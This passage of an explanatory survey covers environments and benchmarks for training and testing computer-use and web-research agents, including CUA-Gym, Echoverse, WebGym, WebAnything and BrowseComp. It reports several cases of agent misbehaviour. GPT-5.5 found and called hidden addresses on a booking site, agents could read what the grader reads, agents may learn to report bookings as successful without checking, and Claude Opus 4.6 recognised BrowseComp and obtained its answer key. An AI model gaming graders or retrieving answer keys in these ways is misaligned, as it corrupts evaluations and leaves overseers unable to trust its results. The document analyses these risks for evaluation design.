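Accepted items go through two filters. In the first, models from several developers look for contradictions, unclear wording and graders that are easy to fool, and a majority has to approve each item, sometimes with a reworded instruction. This removed about 3,100 items. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempts the task several times. Both the grader and a model judge, which compares the final screenshot with a checklist, score each attempt. If both give every attempt 0, the pipeline drops the task as probably impossible. If their average scores differ too much, the item goes back to the Discriminator. The pipeline also removes some of the tasks that Sonnet solves on the first try. The second filter removed another 1,278 items, bringing the total rejected to about 12% of roughly 36,500.

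A test run reveals a loose grader only if the agent makes a mistake that the grader misses. Sonnet is unlikely to write six zeros when the instruction says five digits, so its attempts would probably not expose the fault in the spreadsheet task. A weaker model in training attempts each task many more times and is more likely to make that mistake. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some checks may still be too loose and that their graders, like OSWorld's, ignore how an agent reached the final state.

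The finished items cover 16 desktop programs and the 94 mock applications, with an average of 292 items per environment. Wang and colleagues state that every application has at least 1,000 items, which doesn't fit this average. The pipeline labelled 45% of the items hard, and 38% involve more than one application.

### How the mock applications work

Real websites are poor places to train because they require logins, limit automated traffic and can't be reset, so CUA-Gym uses imitations. To choose which products to imitate, Wang and colleagues used O*NET (the US government's database of occupations) and the Anthropic Economic Index to estimate how often people use each kind of software. The products include Gmail, Slack, Jira and Salesforce, though the released imitations have generic names.

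Three more agents build each application. The Plan Agent researches the real product and writes a specification of its layout, features and data. The Dev Agent writes the code. The Web Agent opens the result in an automated browser, tries every button and field, and reports anything that differs from the specification. The Dev and Web Agents repeat this until no serious fault remains. People review applications that never reach that point. The median application has about 5,700 lines of code, 14 routes (roughly, pages) and 5 types of data record.

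As in OSWorld 2.0, a structured description sets an application's starting contents. Wang and colleagues call this *state injection*. The same mail program can start with an empty inbox, a few threads about a deadline or a large backlog, without any change to its code. For one task, the script fills the Slack imitation with ten users and a message containing the results of a poll on ten proposed features. The agent must turn these results into a five-slide presentation and export it as a PDF. For tasks that change the application's contents, the grader can request the contents from before and after the run and a list of the differences.

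With *session isolation*, each run has its own random identifier, and the application keeps each run's data separate. Many agents can therefore use one copy of the application at the same time without seeing each other's changes, and resetting one run doesn't affect the others.

However, an agent could in principle read whatever the grader reads, because the identifier appears in the address that the browser opens and the interface for reading and changing the contents is on the same site. GPT-5.5 found and called hidden addresses on a booking site in OSWorld 2.0, so this is a realistic concern. The imitations also leave out logins, network delays, traffic limits and server failures, so agents get no practice handling them.

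### Training with GSPO

Wang and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. They first trained the models to imitate 3,578 successful trajectories from Claude Sonnet 4.6, then applied reinforcement learning on 10,858 of the 32,112 items, in more than 80 environments. Up to 2,000 virtual machines ran in parallel. Training took about five days, on 192 GPUs for the smaller model and 512 for the larger one.

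The training method was group sequence policy optimisation, or GSPO. It keeps GRPO's comparison within a group of runs but limits the size of each update differently. GRPO applies the limit to every token (a word or part of a word) separately. For token $y_{i,t}$ in run $i$, it compares the probabilities under the new and the old version of the model:

$$w_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})}$$

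Here $h_{i,t}$ is everything that came before the token. GSPO computes a single ratio for the whole run $\tau_i$, which is the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$\rho_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\tau_i)}\right)^{1/|\tau_i|}$$

The update then raises the average of $\rho_i \hat{A}_i$ over the group, where $\hat{A}_i$ is the run's advantage. A run with a positive advantage stops contributing once its ratio rises above $1+\varepsilon$, and a run with a negative advantage stops once its ratio falls below $1-\varepsilon$.

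Suppose an update makes one token in a successful run of 1,000 tokens three times as likely and leaves the others unchanged. In GRPO, that token's ratio is 3, above a limit of 1.2, so it stops contributing to the update. In GSPO, the run's ratio is $3^{1/1000} \approx 1.001$, so all its tokens still contribute. This helps with the two Qwen models because they are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few parts of the network. A small update can send a token through different parts and change its probability abruptly, and averaging over the run smooths this out. With the reported $\varepsilon$ of 0.2, GSPO's limit takes effect only once a run's tokens have become about 20% more or less likely on average, so it probably seldom took effect.

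The researchers also stopped dividing by the group's standard deviation, which can make a little partial credit count as much as a full success. The advantage was each run's score minus the group's mean, $\hat{A}_i = r_i - \mu$. In the groups of 16 used here, if the other 15 runs score 0, a full success has an advantage of 0.94 and a run that scores 0.30 has an advantage of 0.28. Training would still reinforce typing cell names into the spreadsheet, but less than a third as strongly as solving the task.

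### Large gains on the desktop, small gains on the web

| Model | OSWorld-Verified, before | After | WebArena, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 54.5% | 62.1% | 40.8% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 62.2% | 72.6% | 54.0% | 56.0% |

After training, the smaller model matched the untrained larger one on the desktop test, and the larger one nearly reached Claude Sonnet 4.6, which produced the warm-up trajectories, at 72.9%. These gains came from reinforcement learning. After the warm-up alone, the smaller model scored about 53%, slightly less than before any training.

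WebArena is a better test of how well the skills transfer than OSWorld-Verified, because its websites are not among the 94 imitations, while OSWorld-Verified uses programs that also appear in the training items. Some of the largest gains on OSWorld-Verified were in LibreOffice Calc and the code editor VS Code, so part of the improvement may be familiarity with those programs. On WebArena, the larger model gained 2.0 points, or about 16 of 812 tasks. Wang and colleagues did their largest training runs only once, so this gain could be chance. Sonnet is still well ahead on WebArena, at 65.6%.

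During reinforcement learning, the models began to send several actions in one step, such as typing text and pressing Enter. The smaller model went from about one action per step to between 1.4 and 1.9, and trajectories became 33–45% shorter with no loss of performance. Sending that many actions per step would by itself cut the number of steps by 29–47%, so the models probably carried out about as many actions as before but checked the screen less often. The reward did not directly encourage this, but runs were limited to 100 steps, and those that finished in time tended to earn higher rewards. The larger model still mostly checked the screen when an action's outcome was uncertain. For example, it sent 91% of its left clicks alone.

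### Ten environments or eighty

Wang and colleagues tested whether variety matters by fine-tuning the smaller model on three sets of Sonnet's successful trajectories from the mock applications. They used imitation learning because repeating reinforcement learning for each set would have cost too much.

| Environments | Trajectories | Trajectories per environment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,000 | 300 |
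| 80 | 3,000 | 38 |
| 80 | 6,000 | 75 |

Going from 10 to 80 environments with the same number of trajectories improved scores on OSWorld-Verified modestly, and doubling the trajectories improved them substantially more. In these results, the amount of data mattered more than its variety. Wang and colleagues conclude that more trajectories can't replace more environments, but the experiment doesn't test this, because no model was trained on 6,000 trajectories from 10 environments. More data also helped in the reinforcement learning runs. Of three training sets with 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 items, the largest led to the highest scores, which had not levelled off by the end of training.

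### Echoverse: twelve deeper environments

Pandya, Gupta and colleagues at Microsoft Research built only 12 environments for *Echoverse* and concentrated on making each one deep. They call an environment deep if an agent can complete every workflow its tasks require through the interface, and each workflow leaves a result that a grader can check. A booking site with dozens of pages is therefore shallow if its tasks require setting the number of guests and the interface doesn't allow it. EchoStay, their imitation of a lodging site, has about 87 routes and 23 database tables with 180,000 rows. The median CUA-Gym application has 14 routes, though the two teams may count routes differently.

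The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 21,009 successful trajectories from GPT-5.4. Its average score rose from 36.5% to 67.1% on 14 sets of test tasks, all from the same 12 environments or new versions of two of them. GPT-5.4 averaged 80.7%. As with CUA-Gym, the gains were much smaller on unfamiliar sites. The model improved from 66.5% to 71.5% on WebVoyager and from 40.5% to 43.4% on Online-Mind2Web, which both use public websites.

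The direct evidence that depth helps comes from tests on two real sites, Allrecipes and Hugging Face. The team built shallow imitations of them with short, self-contained tasks and deep ones in which early choices affect later steps, then trained one model on each kind. On the real Allrecipes, the starting model completed 80% of the tasks, the model with shallow training 75%, and the one with deep training 85%. On the real Hugging Face, the scores were 48%, 48% and 65%, in the same order.

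The drop on Allrecipes is about two tasks, because the test had only a few dozen per site. The gain on Hugging Face, about 6 of 37 tasks, is better evidence. However, the deep environments also came with longer and more connected tasks, so either the depth or the tasks could explain the difference. Pandya and colleagues claim only that shallow environments can be worse than no training, and do not estimate how much depth helps.

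They also argue that environments should target failures that researchers have observed. Two of the 12 do this by presenting one kind of control in many designs, date pickers in one and nested search filters in the other. The team tested the models on designs that were not in the training data:

| Training | Unseen date pickers | Unseen filter panels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 62.8% |
| Date pickers | 54.0% | 82.1% |
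| Filters | 50.7% | 84.1% |
| Both | 57.3% | 84.8% |

Practice with filters alone raised the score on date pickers by 16.7 points, almost as much as practice with date pickers did. Practice with date pickers alone also improved the score on filters almost as much as practice with filters did. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from practice with web controls in general. Practice with the exact control the model struggles with added only two or three points.

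The evidence for repairing environments is stronger. Pandya and colleagues treat each failed run as a possible sign of a fault in the application, the task or the grader. In EchoStay, a booking application, a control for the number of guests didn't register agents' input, and fixing it recovered 15 of 24 blocked bookings. In a forum application, repairing the interface and speeding up pages raised the number of tasks solved in one group of 37 from 0 to 36. Training on these failures before the repairs could have taught a model to avoid controls that work elsewhere.

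A model trained on EchoStay's tasks scored 38.5% after two rounds of repairs to the site, up from 16.2% before them. However, each model was tested on its own version of the site, and the repairs also changed the set of tasks. Some of the increase may therefore come from fixes to the test itself.

The team also ran reinforcement learning on only 353 distinct tasks from five of the environments. They kept tasks that the model had solved in one, two or three of four attempts, so that most groups of runs would contain both successes and failures. The score on 125 held-out tasks from the same environments rose from 58.8% to 68.0%. This gain is about as large as CUA-Gym's gain on OSWorld-Verified from training on 10,858 items, although the two tests are not comparable.

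### Real programs and their graders

In *Gym-Anything*, Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026) had agents install real software instead of building imitations. They selected 200 applications, including tools for radiology, astronomy and accounting, by estimating how much US economic output depends on each. One agent wrote the installation scripts, found realistic data and had to provide screenshots and logs as evidence that everything worked. A second agent audited this evidence, because the first often reported success when the program was stuck on a set-up screen or contained placeholder data. In a trial with ten applications, auditors using a different model from the first agent found an average of 2.1 more problems per environment than auditors using the same model, though most were minor. For each application, a cheaper model then generated 75 more tasks from five that an agent had tried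 out. After filtering, 12,103 tasks remained.

A model judge grades these tasks with a checklist. It also receives facts from the set-up scripts, such as the location of a tumour in a medical scan, because a script for the starting state can reveal the right answer. CUA-Gym hides all such scripts from the agent that writes the grader, because a script for the golden state shows only one way of producing the right answer.

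On 60 runs, this judge agreed with people 93.3% of the time. Model-written grading scripts, which CUA-Gym also uses, agreed only 43.3% of the time, mostly because they couldn't read the agent's files correctly. This shows how bad such scripts can be without reliable testing, but the figure doesn't carry over to CUA-Gym, where a script that can't read the golden file would fail the Orchestrator's test.

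*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma et al., 2026) tests its graders more thoroughly. For each of 33 desktop applications, agents write reusable functions that inspect the software's state, for example through the browser's debugging interface or LibreOffice's programming interface. Each task's grader combines about seven of these checks. To find grader errors, a strong agent attempts about 15 fairly easy tasks per application, and a model evaluator judges the results separately. If the evaluator and grader disagree and the grader is at fault, an agent repairs the grader and reruns it on the same saved result.

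Wei and colleagues report that these graders agree with people more closely than a model judge does, especially on details that screenshots don't show. This seems to contradict Aggarwal and colleagues, but the two studies tested their scripts to different degrees, and only the judge in *Gym-Anything* had facts from the set-up scripts. The repairs in *OpenComputer* use a model's verdict as the reference, so any error that the grader and the evaluator share will remain.

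The 1,000 tasks in *OpenComputer* are also a useful check on OSWorld-Verified scores:

| Model | OSWorld-Verified | OpenComputer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | 68.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.5% | 64.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 73.1% | 58.8% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 56.2% | 32.3% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 46.1% | 10.9% |
| GUI-OWL-1.5-8B | 52.3% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.4 lost less than 7 points, but GUI-OWL, a small open model, lost almost 47. Some small models may have learned mainly what OSWorld requires, or the tasks in *OpenComputer* may be harder in ways that hurt weak models most. The comparison doesn't include the CUA-Gym models, so it's unclear how much of their improvement would show up on *OpenComputer*.

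### Number against depth

Echoverse provides some of the best evidence for using more environments. When Pandya and colleagues increased the number of trajectories from 6,400 to 20,000 without adding environments, the WebVoyager score barely changed (54.8% to 55.6%) and the Online-Mind2Web score fell from 40.1% to 37.2%. Adding environments continued to raise the WebVoyager score. By contrast, in CUA-Gym's experiment, extra trajectories helped more than extra environments.

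The two results may be compatible. CUA-Gym went from about 38 to 75 trajectories per environment, while Echoverse's lower figure was already over 500. Extra trajectories could help a lot at first and then stop helping once a model has learned what it can from an environment. This is only a guess, since the two teams used different models, environments and tests.

Aggarwal and colleagues trained a very small model, with 2 billion parameters, on different portions of their data. Its average score rose by roughly 3.5 points each time they doubled either the number of applications or the number of tasks per application. With the same amount of data, covering more applications therefore had no clear advantage, even on a test that included all 200. But the model achieved only 22–27% of the possible gain on applications left out of training, compared with 65–87% on those it had trained on. This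 is a good reason to build environments for the software that people want agents to use. It is weaker evidence about whether variety produces general skill, and larger models may transfer more of what they learn between programs.

None of these experiments compares many simple environments with a few deep ones given equal resources. A fair test would train one copy of a model on, say, 80 simple applications and another on 10 deep ones, with the same number of trajectories and tasks of similar length, and then evaluate both on software from neither set. Both sets would also need equally reliable graders. Otherwise, deep environments might appear better only because their developers, with fewer environments to check, had more time to find broken graders.

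## WebGym and WebAnything: training on live websites or on local copies

CUA-Gym's mock applications imitate well-known products but contain invented data. To prepare agents for particular websites, developers can train them on the live sites or build local copies. Live sites are real and varied, but they change between visits. They also have the problems that led CUA-Gym to use imitations, such as logins, limits on bots and no way to reset the site. A local copy avoids these problems but may lack behaviour that a task depends on. For agents that only read, a frozen document collection may be enough.

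*WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent on live sites, while *WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) built local copies of 244 sites. *GUI-GENESIS* (Cao, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches directly on mobile apps. Its results suggest that they train agents about equally well and that copies cost far less to run.

### WebGym's tasks

Bai and colleagues pooled tasks from ten public collections. About 98% came from two of them: InSTA-v3, which has roughly one task for each of 146,000 websites, and PAE-WebVoyager, which has 128,000 synthetic tasks on only 13 sites. OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote a rubric for each task, listing the facts a successful run must establish. A task's difficulty is its number of facts, with up to three counted as easy, four to six as medium, and seven or more as hard.

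GPT-4o also used the rubrics to create easier tasks. One original task asks for an upcoming concert in the US or Canada by a prize winner of the Chopin Competition. Its rubric has two facts about the concert's eligibility, three about the pianist and four about the concert's details, so its difficulty is 9. A new task can use any one or two of these groups, as long as at least one has three or more facts. This gives five new tasks, with difficulties from 3 to 7.

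The finished training set has 292,092 tasks on 127,645 websites. About 80% are easy, and 20 sites account for about half of all tasks. The number of facts is only a rough measure of difficulty. For example, one task is to find out how much to feed an adult British Shorthair cat of a certain weight and activity level. It counts as medium because the rubric lists each detail about the cat, but the answer could be in a single table. Agents needed an average of 7.8 steps to answer easy tasks and 11.9 for hard ones.

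For testing, Bai and colleagues set aside 1,167 tasks, each from a different website, and removed all other tasks on those sites from the training set. WebGym's source collections include public benchmarks such as BrowseComp and Online-Mind2Web, so anyone who trains on WebGym needs to check for overlap before reporting scores on those benchmarks.

### Grading from screenshots

GPT-4o also judges each run. It picks out the relevant screenshots, checks each fact in the rubric against them, and then checks that they support every claim in the agent's answer. The reward is 1 if every check passes and 0 otherwise. If the original collection supplied a correct answer, that answer overrides GPT-4o's judgment.

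In one task, the agent had to say which food groups the Whole30 diet eliminates and why it eliminates each one. The agent listed the foods but gave only general reasons. A judge without the rubric passed this run, but the judge with the rubric failed it, and so did a human.

On 80 runs that people had also graded, the rubrics made GPT-4o's passes more reliable but caused it to reject more correct runs. This is a reasonable trade in WebGym because the agent learns only by imitating its successful runs, so wrongly rejecting a run just wastes it. But the same judging method also produces the test scores, so part of any improvement could come from the agent learning what the judge accepts.

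### Asynchronous rollouts

Producing rollouts on live sites is slow because pages take different times to load and tasks take different numbers of steps. In a synchronous system, the model receives screenshots from a group of browsers all at once, so every browser must wait for the slowest one before the next step. The CPUs that run the browsers therefore sit idle while the GPUs run the model, and the GPUs sit idle while the browsers load pages.

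WebGym runs browsers asynchronously, so none has to wait for the others. It sends each screenshot to the model as soon as the page is ready, and starts another task when a run ends. It also keeps separate queues for loading pages, taking screenshots and executing actions. With a single queue, a burst of new tasks would delay screenshots behind page loads and leave the GPUs waiting.

This system used 128 CPUs and 24 H100 GPUs to collect 1,800 trajectories in 30 minutes. The trajectories averaged 13.2 steps, so the system collected about 13 steps per second. With 64 CPUs, collection took 48.6 minutes, compared with 264 minutes for a synchronous system.

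These figures exclude training, which WebGym alternates with collecting rollouts. *AsyncWebRL* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) overlaps the two and keeps the browsers running between rounds. This raised throughput, including training, from 1,050–1,300 trajectories per hour to about 3,100.

Overlapping creates a new problem, because the model may change while a run is still in progress. GRPO's limit on each update applies to the model's distance from the version that produced the run, and some of that distance now comes from earlier updates. AsyncWebRL therefore splits the usual probability ratio in two:

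$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{behave}}} = \frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\pi_{\text{behave}}} \cdot \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{prox}}}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{behave}}$ is the model version that produced the token, $\pi_{\text{prox}}$ is the model at the start of the current update, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model during the update. The limit applies only to the last factor, so a rollout's age alone no longer triggers it. This roughly halved how often the limit took effect.

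AsyncWebRL also corrects a bias against learning from failures. Its version of GRPO originally gave every run the same total weight. Failed runs averaged 12.5 steps and successful ones 5.1, so each step in a successful run counted about 2.4 times as much as a step in a failed one. Giving all steps equal weight made runs shorter without reducing the success rate.

### Gains on unfamiliar websites

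Both projects trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and tested it on the 1,167 tasks from unseen sites:

| Training | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 11.2% | 0.0% | 26.2% |
| WebGym | 50.9% | 24.1% | 4.8% | 42.9% |
| AsyncWebRL | 52.4% | 34.3% | 7.1% | 45.4% |

These are the highest test scores reached at any point during training, which makes them slightly too optimistic. The gain over the untrained model is still far too large to be chance. The improvement on hard tasks from 4.8% to 7.1% is much less certain. The averages imply that roughly 100 of the test tasks are hard, so it amounts to two or three tasks. (The abstract of *WebGym* on the CVPR conference's website gives different figures, with nearly a million tasks and a rise from 21.8% to 28.5%.)

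WebGym also provides evidence that training on varied subjects helps. When Bai and colleagues removed about half of the subject areas from the training set, the best score fell from 34.5% to 31.0%. About 150,000 tasks remained, far more than the agent attempted, so repetition doesn't explain the drop. A shorter step limit helped even more, raising the best score from 38.2% to 42.9%, perhaps because the agent no longer learned from runs that succeeded only after many unnecessary steps.

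During training, live sites also blocked the agent more and more often. GPT-4o detects blocked runs, and WebGym stops using sites that block frequently. The agent is also instructed to go to another site if it meets a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep bots out. Training therefore shifts towards sites that allow bots, which may differ from the ones users need.

### How WebAnything rebuilds a site

WebAnything starts from a web address. An agent called the Explorer–Builder browses the real site and records the structure, styling and images of its pages, along with what each page looked like before and after an action. It then writes a local web application that reproduces what it recorded.

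The system freezes each finished version, and a separate agent, the Verifier, tests it in a browser but can't edit the code. If the recordings show how the site should behave, the Builder repairs the copy. Otherwise, the Builder goes back to the real site to find out.

As in CUA-Gym, separating the builder from the checker exposed problems that the builder missed. Of 219 cases that had passed the Builder's own checks, the Verifier passed 56, failed 139 and reported 24 as blocked by the real site. Xie and colleagues found concrete evidence of a defect in only 39 of these cases, so many of the other failures may reflect different test conditions.

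The pages of a copy share their data, so a booking draft saved on one page is available on others. Before each task, software restores the original database and, if necessary, logs in a fictional user. These features don't always work at first. In the copy of the travel site Ctrip, the database was on a read-only disk, so favourites, booking drafts and the reset all failed until the system repaired them.

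### From 244 sites to 5,856 trajectories

A model uses the pages, functions and data in a copy to write tasks and hidden conditions for success. Scripts check that the necessary pages and facts exist. An agent then attempts each task in a browser, and an evaluator checks its answer or the final state of the site. The pipeline accepts only tasks that the agent completes. Completion is good evidence that a task is possible, but this rule excludes tasks that are too hard for the agent.

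| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Local copies | 244 sites |
| Construction records | 85 sites: 59 passed, 15 blocked, 6 failed, 5 without reports |
| Accepted tasks, first batch | 6,172 on 74 sites |
| Accepted tasks, second batch | 6,812 on 229 sites |
| Trajectories used for training | 5,856, covering 5,167 distinct tasks |
| Training samples (single steps) | 60,517 |

The training trajectories also needed a good average score for process, completion and efficiency. Xie and colleagues don't report how many proposed tasks failed, so the table doesn't show the pipeline's overall success rate.

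Some of the 244 copies also don't work fully. All returned a homepage, but those of Cohere and United Airlines were blank. Xie and colleagues reviewed 113 copies more closely and found no confirmed problems in 70. The recorded cost of model calls averaged $2.63 per site for 84 sites. This figure leaves out some calls and works out to only about two cents per million input tokens, so the true cost is probably higher.

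### Looking right and working right

To check fidelity, Xie and colleagues compared their copies with those of WebHarbor, a project in which people and coding agents rebuild sites together. Three annotators looked at 14 pages from five sites without knowing which project had made each copy. They judged WebAnything's version closer to the original on 12 pages and rated the two versions equal on the other two.

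However, WebHarbor's copies worked better, passing 23 of 30 tests of functions such as search, forms and saving, compared with 19 for WebAnything's. Appearance is evidently a poor guide to whether an agent can complete a task. On another five sites, WebAnything's copies passed 29 of 33 tests, and those of VeriEnv, an automated system, passed 21. Some of WebAnything's copies in that comparison came from existing collections, so the result doesn't reflect its construction method alone.

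### What training on the copies gained

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on the 5,856 trajectories and tested it on three other benchmarks:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| REAL, tasks completed | 22 of 91 | 31 of 91 |
| Odysseys-Easy, conditions met | 19.7% | 26.0% |
| Odysseys-Easy, tasks completed | 2 of 44 | 4 of 44 |
| WebArena-Verified, overall | 16.4% | 29.7% |

On REAL, the model after training solved 15 tasks that it had failed before and failed six that it had solved. If training had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time.

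The gain on WebArena-Verified is stronger evidence. The success rate on tasks that require changing something rose from 10.5% to 42.0%. On tasks that require looking something up, the rate fell from 20.8% to 12.0%. The trained model scored 32.3% on these lookup tasks when the grader ignored the required answer format, but Xie and colleagues didn't rescore the untrained model this way, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from formatting.

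REAL and WebArena-Verified run on local sites, so success on them doesn't show that the skills carry over to the live web. On Odysseys, which includes real sites such as Amazon and YouTube, the model completed only two more tasks.

### The same agent trained both ways

Cao and colleagues provide better evidence on this question. They trained one copy of an agent on live mini-apps inside WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, and another on local imitations. Each imitation covers a single task and includes code that grades the result. People then judged both agents on 149 new tasks in the real apps.

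| Training | Grader during training | Real tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | none | 36.9% |
| Live apps | model judge | 40.9% |
| Local copies | model judge | 41.6% |
| Local copies | code | 42.3% |

The results for live apps and copies with code differ by only two tasks, so it is safer to conclude that they did about equally well, though Cao and colleagues conclude that the copies were better. The copies were much faster and cheaper. An action took 0.42 seconds instead of 4.81, and using copies for a pass through about 1,000 tasks, with 12 runs each, saved over $28,000, mostly in phone rental.

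The copies also revealed errors by the model judge. It passed 63.8% of the untrained agent's runs on the 149 local test tasks, while the checking code passed 38.9%. In one ride-booking task, the judge missed that the agent had chosen the wrong intermediate stops.

### Booking a table

Suppose a user wants a table for four at a particular restaurant at 7 pm on Friday. On the live site, a judge like WebGym's can check screenshots for the restaurant, date, time, party size and confirmation. It can't check the restaurant's records, and it might miss a wrong date, as the other judge missed the wrong stops. If the restaurant is full at 7 pm, every run fails, even if the agent correctly reports that no table is available.

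A mistaken click on the live site can reserve a real table for the wrong day. The restaurant may turn away other guests, and the user may owe a fee for not showing up. Even if every run succeeds, an agent that attempts the task 16 times, as in CUA-Gym's training, could reserve 16 tables that someone would have to cancel. WebGym's instructions to its agent don't mention bookings or purchases. The 2026 test incidents, covered later, show that agents under test can do much more serious damage.

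WebAnything's 244 sites include the booking service OpenTable. If the copy supports reservations, a grader can compare the stored booking with the request, and a reset deletes the booking. But Xie and colleagues prohibit payments, posts and changes to real accounts by default, so the Explorer probably never observed what happens after the final click. The copy is therefore likely to be least accurate at that step, which is also where practice on the real site does the most harm. The real site might require a card or a code sent by text message, or show that someone else has just taken the table. If the copy always confirms the booking, an agent may learn to report success without checking.

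*Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) records web traffic and replays it to agents, and also generates new sites based on real ones. The replayed traffic is authentic, but recording doesn't solve this problem, because a recording can include a confirmed booking only if someone made one at the time. Developers could train agents to search and compare on live sites and to book on copies. They would still need to test the final step on the real site, with a person ready to cancel the booking.

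## BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus: testing web research with short answers

Testing an agent on the live web carries less risk if it only reads pages, because it can't make a reservation by mistake. Grading is harder, because a person may need hours to check a piece of research. BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in April 2025, avoids this problem by asking 1,266 questions whose answers are only a few words long. The best models now answer about 91% of them correctly, but some answers have leaked onto the web, and in two runs Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 identified the test and obtained the answer key.

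BrowseComp-Plus keeps 830 of BrowseComp's questions and replaces the web with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Researchers can then tell whether an agent failed to find the evidence or found it but failed to use it.

### Writing questions backwards

BrowseComp's question writers started with the answer. In an invented example, a writer picks an obscure conference paper on river ice and looks up its three authors. The first once played handball for a national team, the second grew up in a town whose only bridge collapsed in the 1970s, and the third later became a mayor. The writer lists these facts in the question, adds that the paper appeared at a hydrology conference between 2010 and 2016, and asks for the paper's title.

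Anyone can check a proposed title in minutes by opening the paper and three biographies, but finding the paper takes much longer. If the conferences published 6,000 papers in those years, with three authors each, there are up to 18,000 biographies to look up, and search engines can't filter hydrologists by what happened to the bridge in their home town. A good searcher starts with the clue that leaves the fewest candidates, perhaps the mayor with a background in hydrology, and uses the other clues to confirm or reject each candidate.

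According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), the writers also confirmed that ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research agent couldn't answer their questions. To test the questions on people, OpenAI had the writers attempt one another's without AI assistance and let them give up after two hours. They gave up on 70.8% of 1,255 questions, according to OpenAI's BrowseComp paper. Of their answers to the rest, 86.4% matched the intended ones, so they solved about a quarter of all the questions they attempted.

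Some answers that didn't match the intended one may have been correct. Writing a question backwards from its answer guarantees that the intended answer fits the clues, but the writer can't check every other candidate. If there were a second paper by a handball player, a future mayor and someone from an unlucky town, it would also fit, and the grader would reject it.

### Scores from 2025 to 2026

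In OpenAI's first results, GPT-4o with browsing answered 1.9% of the questions and the released version of Deep Research answered 51.5%. The table shows how far scores have risen since then. The figures for the first half of 2026 come from Steel.dev's *BrowseComp* page, and those for September from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra.

| Date | Model | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | GPT-4o with browsing | 1.9% |
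| April 2025 | Deep Research | 51.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, one agent | 83.7% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, several agents | 86.6% |
| First half of 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 82.7% |
| First half of 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro Max | 83.4% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 87.4% |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% |

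The order of the leading models is uncertain. Astra's lead over Opus 5 is about nine questions, and OpenAI reports each model's best score at any reasoning effort. Steel.dev also lists a score of 92.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which would put it ahead of Astra. OpenRouter, which sells access to many models, tested four models with four search providers. Its best result was 89.0% for Opus 5 using Perplexity's search, with a 95% range of 86.2% to 91.3%, which is consistent with OpenAI's figure for that model.

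These scores also depend on how much searching the harness allows. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports runs of up to 10 million tokens per question. Whenever the model's input reached 50,000 tokens, the harness had it summarise its earlier work and continue. Most questions needed far fewer tokens than the limit, but raising it from 1 million to 10 million made a substantial difference on the hardest ones. The human solvers were limited to two hours, so comparing their success rate with Astra's is weak evidence of who searches better.

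### What a short answer leaves out

BrowseComp's grader, like OSWorld's, scores only the result and not how the agent reached it, so a lucky guess counts as much as a proven answer. An agent also gains nothing by admitting that it found no answer, so guessing is always worthwhile. Every question has an answer, whereas real researchers sometimes have to conclude that the evidence doesn't exist.

Someone who relies on an agent's research also needs to know which sources support it. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared the documents that agents cited with those that people had marked as evidence. Only 58.5% of the documents GPT-4.1 cited were marked as evidence, compared with 91.8% for OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 scored 83.4% on this measure but cited only 62.3% of the evidence.

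Many research questions have no short answer. For example, an agent that reviews the treatments for a disease has to choose what to cover, weigh studies that disagree and explain its conclusion. BrowseComp tests the searching that such a review needs, but not the judgement or writing. Grading those requires a different method, such as the rubrics in DR Tulu.

### How answers leak into a search

Contamination means that test answers reach the model. This can happen through the training data, so OpenAI publishes BrowseComp's questions and answers in scrambled form, with a marker that helps developers filter them out. An agent that searches the live web can also come across the answers during the test, even if its training data was clean.

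Researchers cause some of these leaks. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* prints a BrowseComp question about a 1990s television series in plain text as an example. An agent that searches for the clues in that question may find the paper. It would learn from this paper only that the question belongs to a test, but it may also learn the answer from a paper that shows how an agent solved the question.

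Repeated testing also leaves traces on the web. Some shopping sites automatically create a public page for each search a visitor makes, so an agent's search terms can stay online for later agents to find, as the LessWrong post *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents* points out.

Developers can block pages that are known to contain answers, or every page that mentions the test by name. But a page that repeats a question without naming the test can still get through. For Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Anthropic therefore also had a model check every transcript for leaks. People reviewed the runs it flagged and marked the answer wrong if they confirmed a leak.

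### The answer key

Anthropic published *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* in March 2026, after an improved search for leaks found cases that the company had missed. Eleven of these were in runs with several agents, where one copy of the model divides up the work but has no tools of its own, while other copies search, read pages and run code. In nine of the 11, the agents had come across leaked answers.

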